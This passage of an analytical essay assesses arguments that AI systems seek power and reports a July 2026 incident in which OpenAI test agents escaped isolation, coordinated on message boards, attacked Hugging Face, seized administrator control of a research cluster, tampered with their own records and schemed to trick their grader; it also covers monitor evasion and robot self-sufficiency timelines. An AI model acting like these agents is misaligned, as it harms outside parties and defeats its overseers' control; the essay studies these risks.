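In another objection, developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the example of the doors, this is like adding 100 kinds of sheep-counting behind the first door, which would make it the best choice for 101 goals out of 104. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But surely a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, in which case the number of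 states was never a good guide to behaviour and isn't much of a guide to shutdown either. A defender can reply that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways an agent would care about, but that is already a claim about the agent's goals.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can infer little from shuffled goals about an agent that has learned its values. His example is that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle his values among those four outcomes would make him prefer one of the crimes. His preference for helping isn't luck, though, because his upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes an AI system's.

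How well training does this is an empirical question, and Thorstad is more optimistic about it than his evidence justifies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so that it could test treatments. When Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, it refused on moral grounds. That is good evidence that such models understand why the plan would be wrong, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a difficult task. GPT-4o was also far less capable than the agents that gained administrator access at OpenAI in July 2026.

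### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has randomly chosen desires. He still finds little support for most of Bostrom's list. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options or must make a series of choices, her choices are biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later.

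Suppose an agent called Sia is offered ten prizes, one each day. She can take the day's prize or wait for the next, but the game ends once she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because there is a 90 per cent chance that her favourite is still to come.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. In another of his games, Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. A preference for more choices leads her to play roulette. The game is contrived, since staying alive usually brings more choices, but it shows that a preference for more choices can conflict with a preference for survival. Removing people might also leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, because other agents create many of the choices anyone faces.

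Gathering resources also has downsides. If Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery. Some people reply that the downsides would be very small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of desires that are supposed to be unknown. He adds that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. Somebody picking a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

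Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that an agent does not act irrationally just by changing its goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power have roughly this effect.

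Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest with a sixth. The better option depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

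| Agent's goal | Chance of satisfaction if it rules one out | Chance of satisfaction if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Get one particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. The prediction that an agent will seek power is most reliable when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That chance would tempt most agents unless they were already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to take it. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to absolute power, the usefulness of power is a much weaker basis for predicting what an agent will do.

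### Where the philosophers disagree

None of them disputes the arithmetic of the two doors, but Gallow and Tarsney disagree about whether gaining resources is like choosing the second door. In Tarsney's model, two routes can end in the same outcome, so an agent with more money can still get any outcome it could have got without the money. Gallow counts outcomes as different if the agent reached them by different routes, because the agent may care about the route. For example, a system that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating while it seizes more computers. If such preferences count, gaining resources doesn't leave every other option open.

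Turner and colleagues think that when nothing else is known about a trained system's goal, assuming the goal is random is a sensible starting point for predicting what the system will do. Thorstad disagrees. Gallow grants the assumption only to see what follows. Tarsney says he has not argued that real systems will have anything like random goals, so his theorems and Thorstad's objection could both be right.

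They also set different standards. Gallow asks whether catastrophe is the default outcome, and Thorstad asks whether anyone has shown that many intelligent agents would go that far. Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney's standard is the right one for deciding whether to take precautions, but anyone who claims that disaster is nearly certain has to meet the other two.

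### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

Carlsmith treated power-seeking as a single step in his six-premise argument. He has since examined what would make it rational for a particular system to seek power, and he groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

To meet the conditions on agency, a system must be able to make plans, let those plans drive its behaviour, stick to them, and consider plans for gaining power. To meet the conditions on motivation, it must care about results in the world, far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith thinks developers will probably build systems that meet these conditions or come close, because a good assistant needs most of the same abilities. He is much less sure that systems will meet the condition on incentives, because it requires a system to prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative.

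His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the company's payment system. She has to weigh the money and a life on the run, her dislike of lying and stealing, the chance of getting caught and how much she likes her job. Roughly, she should steal only if

p × (value of success − cost of the path) + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of her best alternative

where p is her chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values her present life at 60, the money and life on the run at 80, and getting caught at 0, and that the dishonesty costs her 10. At even odds, stealing is worth 35, so she keeps her job. She would need a chance of success above about 86 per cent to change her mind.

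A system can therefore want more resources without wanting control of everything. An agent might have a computing job that would take 100 hours on one server. Ten of those hours can't be divided between machines, so n servers finish in 10 + 90/n hours. If the job is due in 24 hours, the agent needs seven servers. If it wants to finish as soon as possible, every extra server helps, but going from 100 servers to 1,000 saves less than an hour. Seizing the whole data centre would gain it almost nothing, and it could lose the job if somebody noticed and shut it down.

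If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, the system can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that its scruples allow. Even a slight benefit might then be enough to motivate a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier post by Carlsmith, recalls Bostrom's example of an AI asked to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little effort or sacrifice the takeover would have to involve. For example, someone who wanted to make a paperclip and also spend the week with their family wouldn't leave home for a month to conquer the world, because they would have to give up the time with their family.

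Carlsmith and Tarsney use different methods but reach a similar conclusion, that the motive for a takeover depends on how easy it would be. This supports the superior-intelligence view, in which a system could win easily. It also supports the friction view, because security, rivals and a working off switch make a takeover less likely to succeed and therefore less worth attempting. In the numbers view, the systems would need a stronger motive because they would face a real risk of failure. In the hand-over view, they would need no motive, since people supply the resources themselves.

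### Short tasks and hard ones

Short-term goals weaken premise 1 further. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power but have no time to get it. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short enough that even a very capable agent would have little reason to seize resources on a large scale. He calls the assumption of long-term goals a weak point in the classic argument.

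This protection could fail in several ways. Companies will want agents to pursue some long-term goals, such as growing a business over five years or managing a retirement fund. Training might also produce a longer-term goal than anyone intended. For example, a system trained to be harmless could come to care about preventing harm in the distant future. If a system can gain and use resources quickly enough, even a short-term goal could give it a reason to seek them. Small gains can also add up without any plan to hoard them, because an agent that cares only about today's job has no reason to give back the servers it acquired along the way.

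Defenders of the premise can also reply that a modest-sounding task may be extremely hard. Turner and colleagues recall that Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, imagined a system that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet into computers to do it. For a problem that hard, nobody can know beforehand how much computing power will be enough, and more might always help an agent that has failed so far.

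How much hardware a system would seek depends on how hard its problem is. Suppose that each year of work by one server has an independent 1 per cent chance of solving the problem. The system then needs about 69 server-years for an even chance of success. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about 693,000. A sufficiently hard problem with no deadline could therefore give a system with an otherwise harmless goal a reason to seek many machines.

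A system that wanted more computing power would still have to compare taking it with asking for it. A developer who provides an easy way to request more makes asking more attractive, at least while the developer grants the requests. The system has more to gain from taking the machines if it has been refused and still has an unsolved problem and no deadline.

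## What AI agents have done so far

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hard computer security problems, some of which were impossible to solve. About 1,200 of the agents looked for help they hadn't been offered. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

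This is the fullest public record of a chain in which each step made the next possible or easier. The two main accounts are an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### From a missing file to a research cluster

The chain began in May, while OpenAI was training several new research models, one of which later drove most of the attack. On 12 May an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on a shared internal service, which OpenAI had provided for installing software, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information on the board. By 26 June agents had administrator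 control of the service.

The agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Staff rebuilt it, which deleted the messages, and security tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained access to the internet and started a new message board. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model trained while the first board existed. The rebuild did not remove what the model had learned during weeks of training in which such behaviour sometimes earned a reward.

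The main board in July began when an agent whose task had no solution asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. The next morning, the first agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised the work of hundreds of other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received jobs from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

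On 10 July an agent shared login credentials for several Hugging Face accounts. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on one of the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

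Meanwhile, other agents breached OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says that this breach did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, so there were two chains with the same beginning. Both support premise 3, that each gain makes further gains easier, at least inside computer networks. They are not evidence about gains that cost money or need physical work.

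### The warning signs

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The main ones were:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent's note asking for a missing file | OpenAI reports none at the time |
| Late May | Messages between agents, and forbidden access to the internet | One internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant |
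| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which staff traced to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then evidence that someone had taken over the shared service | Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff investigated and found the rest |

The early signs fit well with Premise 4, that no single step needs to look alarming. An agent that asks for a missing file is doing what a sensible colleague would do, and odd network activity is not very surprising during a test of hacking skill.

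On 5 July, staff discovered an administrator-level takeover and took the service offline the same day, so they clearly didn't mistake it for an ordinary fault. But they dealt only with the takeover and missed the sequence of steps it was part of. The staff who responded on 27 June had already learned that agents were using the service as a message board, and another team had seen similar activity a month before. OpenAI therefore had most of the information it needed to recognize the sequence, but it was spread among people who hadn't put it together. Even an alarming step may not lead people to discover the others, because they can fix that step and carry on.

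OpenAI had several chances to discover the chain from these signs, but these chances were probably not independent. Anyone who assumed that agents in separate tests act separately would have underestimated every sign because of that assumption, and checks on isolated steps tend to fail in this way.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data were affected. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, 68 days after the note about the missing file. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

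OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring covers agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and it did not run on the July tests. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

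### Why the agents sought more access

The agents were trying to pass a test. Each task asked an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

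(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is good evidence that hard problems can lead agents to seek resources, as Minsky's example of the Riemann hypothesis suggests. Most agents that could finish the job with the resources they already had did not join the board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the longer they reasoned about a task.

Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to get the answer to any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's version would also check how they got the answer. They then attacked Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions online. METR's explanation seems better,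 since many of the agents already had their answers.

Like the AI in Bostrom's paperclip example, the July agents had a modest goal, and their doubt about whether they had met it gave them a reason to keep acquiring access. But they had much more doubt than that AI because they expected to fail.

OpenAI reports that some agents moved further from their tasks and began to gather access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to learn something for the rest of the group.

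The attack is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would work together. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The attack is therefore much weaker evidence that systems from rival developers would work together.

Some of these agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data, though none alerted a person. An agent's objections offer little protection if any other agent can overrule them. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

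Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions. However, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation.

### How much control they gained

The agents reached administrative control, the lowest of the three levels. They could decide what ran on a research cluster, but OpenAI still controlled the machines and took them back. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the main model. It did not find the last running version from the same family until 29 July, so even a company searching its own systems needed more than a week to find everything.

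The agents were not seen to become independent of OpenAI, their host. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and on machines rented by a customer of another company, but the model issuing those commands was still running at OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports a working copy anywhere else. OpenAI could therefore end the activity by shutting down its own systems, which would not have been enough if the model had been running elsewhere.

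Hugging Face ended the incident by shutting out the remaining agents, but the attack had already weakened by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process stopped them but doesn't know what it was. Nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if those agents had kept running.

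Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether such an agent would resist being switched off if being switched off would keep it from getting a good score. The events of July don't show whether it would, because the agents that METR quotes from 13 July noticed only that their credentials had stopped working. One of them attributed this to an overloaded service and waited.

OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. That is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's agent, but it is less reassuring for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents would have broken into something without the safeguards, about ten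 still would with them. Even a few could matter, because the first message board grew from a single note.

### What the investigators could check

Two METR researchers, one of them Cotra, and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and the company had agreed on seven questions to answer, almost entirely about the period from 7 to 13 July. Their work did not cover the training in May and early June, the breach of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how the events began, with the missing file, and how they ended, with the research cluster.

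The evidence for the middle is much better. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main board. The figures for the number of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable.

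The investigators' account of the agents' motives is less certain. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but did catch several mistakes, and could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. The investigators also could not question the main model.

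OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that a brief review of this kind is not a comprehensive investigation of causes. Advocacy groups have asked for a federal investigation, and a group of state attorneys general has told OpenAI to preserve its records.

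### Whether it was halfway to a takeover

Cotra wrote in her newsletter that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that people knew about six months earlier to a full takeover. In a typical case from that time, a single agent altered a test so that its program would pass. Cotra measures the distance by how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-lasting their misaligned goals are, and how much they deceive. She thinks another jump of the same size could give agents a strong motive to maintain a hidden rogue deployment, the first step in her route through an AI company.

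The jump was large by those measures. A group of 1,200 agents ran projects that continued after the agents that started them had finished. But being halfway along such a scale doesn't mean a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Cotra's measures mostly concern what agents are inclined to do, while the later steps in her route depend on companies, governments and armed forces handing over their work. The July incident did not test those steps, which may be the harder half. However, Cotra points out that these agents hardly tried to hide from people. A group that did try might get further before anyone had such a detailed record of it.

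Some critics object to calling the agents "rogue". Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, who says that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". In Buckley's view, people designed a test to reward success, relaxed the normal security and underestimated what the models would do. Haggstrom accepts most of this as a description of events but thinks the conclusion is misleading, because writers such as Bostrom have warned about just this kind of AI, one that pursues the goal it was given whatever the harm to anything else. Haggstrom is right that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI developing a new goal.

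Another concern is that the word "rogue" makes software sound human. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but still treats the incidents as serious. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, goes further and argues that AI cannot act independently, so the word lets companies avoid responsibility. He was responding to later reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian and American government databases, and he doubts that anything restricted them from doing so.

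That doubt would be misplaced for the July incident, because the agents got past controls that OpenAI had set up to isolate them. But Higgins's point about responsibility still stands, even if the agents also did things that nobody told them to do. People at OpenAI chose the safeguards, wrote or selected the tasks, and restarted the tests after finding a serious breach.

Whether the July agents were "rogue" depends on the definition. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model that had developed malicious goals. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By Hammond's definition, the July agents misbehaved but were not rogue.

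*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Full escape and infiltration by an insider remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near. The July agents gained internet access by breaking out, but they still depended on OpenAI's machines to run. Full escape would roughly correspond to independence from the host, and infiltration by an insider to Cotra's hidden deployment. Cotra and Sourbut can both be right, because agents can take a large step towards a hidden deployment without achieving one.

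### Evidence from other tests and companies

METR had studied the possibility of rogue deployments a few months before the attack. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises METR's Frontier Risk Report, which found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The July agents used more extreme means than earlier ones, but their aim was much the same.

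OpenAI had launched the July agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. Their case is still consistent with METR's conclusion that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. The agents were active for 11 days after setting up the new board, while nobody was looking for a conspiracy. Once OpenAI started to investigate, it stopped most of the activity within days.

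As part of the same study, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing its monitoring by acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest thinking in written reasoning, which monitors can read, so METR judged that it would be very hard for a current model to do the same. This protection works only where a company monitors the reasoning, and OpenAI was not doing so in the July tests.

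The UK's AI Security Institute also lost control of agents during a test. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the institute saw sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to Techdirt, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval from one of its maintainers. The agent's activity set off a security alert at the institute. This case is closer to the takeover stories than anything in the Hugging Face attack, because the agent needed a person's help and tried to get it by deception.

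Techdirt also describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did. There are therefore probably other incidents that the public doesn't know about, and the number of known incidents is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

Haggstrom notes that Anthropic also disclosed three cases in the summer of its models reaching the internet during tests and hacking outsiders, the earliest from April. He warns against taking comfort from how common such incidents have become or from the lack of serious harm so far, and asks how long it will be before models hack hospitals and banks.

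These cases support premise 2, that agents can act on the world through networks and code, but they are weaker evidence of the accumulation in premise 3. Techdirt reports that when someone publicly challenged the code in the AI Security Institute's case, the agent made its earlier activity look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This might have let it try again, but it would not have given the agent more machines or money.

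## How fast machines could maintain and expand their own hardware

The agents that broke into OpenAI's research cluster in July 2026 didn't have to keep the machines running, because OpenAI's staff and suppliers did that. A self-sufficient AI system, at the highest of the three levels of control, would have to do all of this work itself. How quickly it could take over depends on when machines could first manage without people and how fast they could then multiply.

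### What Cotra's test requires

Cotra's test imagines that every human is dead. The AI systems would then have to repair and eventually replace power stations, buildings and chips just to avoid shutting down. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that they could start expanding by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same machines. Once those improvements ran out, they would have to build more machines. Later they would also need to find new raw materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

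To pass the test, AI systems must be deployed as well as capable. Systems that knew how to run a power station might still fail if people hadn't given them the robots to do it. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least some output without people. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm.

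Cotra expects AI research to pass through all three stages in about five years. AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, would follow. By then, she thinks, AI systems could learn physical skills from far less data than they need today, so the main remaining work would be putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee thinks this work could take decades.

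### Why Cotra and Lee are forty years apart

Cotra forecasts that AI will become self-sufficient in roughly ten years, while Lee forecasts roughly fifty. In their *Asterisk* discussion, they disagreed more about AI's physical abilities than its mental ones. Cotra recalled Lee saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

Cotra suspects that robots are held back mostly by their software, as self-driving cars were. Lee points to the difficulty of matching human hands and durability. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He also recalls visiting Starship, whose robots are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee therefore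 expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

Durability matters so much because, at a steady rate of production, the number of working robots settles at:

working robots = robots built per year × years each one lasts

Factories that built 10 million robots a year would eventually keep 100 million at work if each robot lasted ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week. A robot population can grow without human help only if each robot does enough work in its lifetime to build more than one replacement.

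Lee's other main concern is knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The profit argument is strong for chip factories, which already can't keep up with demand. Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers those factories depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill that gap, so her date depends heavily on such robots arriving.

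Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper. Those people would be scattered around the world. If the machines needed a metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody would have to be at that mine. He therefore doubts that a few thousand people could ever sustain a large AI population.

The history of sidewalk robots is only modest evidence against Cotra's forecast, because she assumes that much more capable AI will do the engineering. Lee also grants that AI could direct a whole society of willing people, wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. On his view, the difficulty of building good robots would protect people from extinction for much longer than from losing control.

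### What would fail first without people

Without human workers, the machines would lose electricity first. Batteries and generators can power a data centre for hours or days without the grid, but people run the power stations, deliver their fuel and mend the lines. Solar farms and dams need less attention than coal plants, so the sites they supply would last longer.

Cooling is nearly as urgent, since tightly packed chips can overheat within minutes. Software can adjust pumps and fans if operators let it, but it can't replace a leaking pipe.

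A data centre could probably run for weeks or months without repairs, losing capacity as parts failed. Stocks of spare parts might keep it going longer, but each part comes from a factory with its own machines and suppliers.

New chips are the least urgent need and the hardest to meet. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Making replacements depends on some of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few important companies at each stage, in different parts of the world. Engineers at these companies learn much of their work through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found that work hard to copy.

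People still do some of the physical work at each of these stages, and few robots could replace them. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million. Most of these do a narrow range of jobs at a fixed station, so they would be little use for repairing a power line.

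Humanoid robots might be more useful, but Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, that manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but they don't trust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The world's current output of precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every gearbox were used for humanoids.

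They also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They think it is plausible that production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, making 100 million would take another ten years.

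### Whether an AI that removed people would doom itself

AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone today would probably be suicide for an AI system, and so a poor plan for one with long-term goals. The system might believe it could run the supply chain alone, but it would be staking its survival on untested skills. It could test them first, but people could notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they could detect deception.

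That last point is weaker if companies pay for the tests. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as fast as they can. An AI system that learned to run a chip factory would then be doing what its owners wanted, and its progress would look like good business news.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it doesn't consider how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The commenter agreed that the AI would need people for more than zero days, but said the interesting question is how many. People replying to a copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), suggested that an AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware. They also suggested that it might control enough automated industry to have years to learn how to repair and expand its hardware.

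Stockpiles would help too, since the AI would inherit every chip, solar panel and spare part that people left behind. If 15 per cent of its chips failed each year and it could make no more, it would have 52 per cent left after four years. But if its software became twice as efficient every year, roughly the recent pace, those chips could run about eight times as many copies of the AI as the full set could at the start. Efficiency might not keep improving so quickly without thousands of human researchers and a growing supply of chips for experiments. The calculation still suggests that electricity and repairs would be more pressing problems than new chips.

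One of the replies argues that an AI would become self-sufficient most quickly by keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. *The Emergence of Survivable Artificial Intelligence in the Physical World* (Yamakawa, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a list of 21 technical challenges. It estimates that the hardware challenges could take an AI more than 100 years to overcome alone, but far less time with human help. The 100-year figure deserves little weight because it came from ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021.

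The self-defeat argument is therefore a good reason to expect a competent AI to wait, but not an incompetent one. Another reply is that an AI could seize computers and power without thinking through the consequences, then find that nobody is left to maintain the hardware.

### How fast robots could build more robots

Once machines could do all the work, the speed of their growth would depend on how long they took to double their number. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) report in *The Industrial Explosion* that the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. They tentatively estimate that a doubling would take about one year if AI could do all the thinking and control robots as well as people control their bodies, with no other change in physical technology.

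They reach that figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used, so:

years to produce its own value = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1

A robot factory that did as well could produce the value of another factory in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to a year or less. They expect construction time for complex factories to matter little, and they expect round-the-clock operation to offset the labour costs that the estimate leaves out.

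The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot directed by AI would do six times as much work, because it would work day and night and match the most productive people. That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. They then lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, because rapid growth requires new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Replacing paid engineers and managers with free AI labour shortens it again to about a year or less.

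Both methods assume that AI can do all the work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar are also less certain than the one-year figure suggests. They call the paper a rough research note and write at the end of their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

The difference between one year and six is large when growth compounds. Since 2 multiplied by itself 3.32 times is 10:

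years for tenfold growth = 3.32 × doubling time

Tenfold growth would take about 20 years at six years per doubling, and 3.3 years at one year per doubling. The number of factory robots grew in 2025 at a rate that would double it in eight years, and a tenfold increase at that pace would take about 27 years.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, this learning would shorten the time to tenfold growth only slightly, from 3.3 years to 3.2, but would cut the time to hundredfold growth from 6.6 years to 4.7.

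### What the whole economy would need

Making robots takes steel, electricity, mines and roads as well as robot factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) accounts for these with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces the human workers in the tables with robots and computer chips. He then calculates the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together if the economy reinvested everything it produced.

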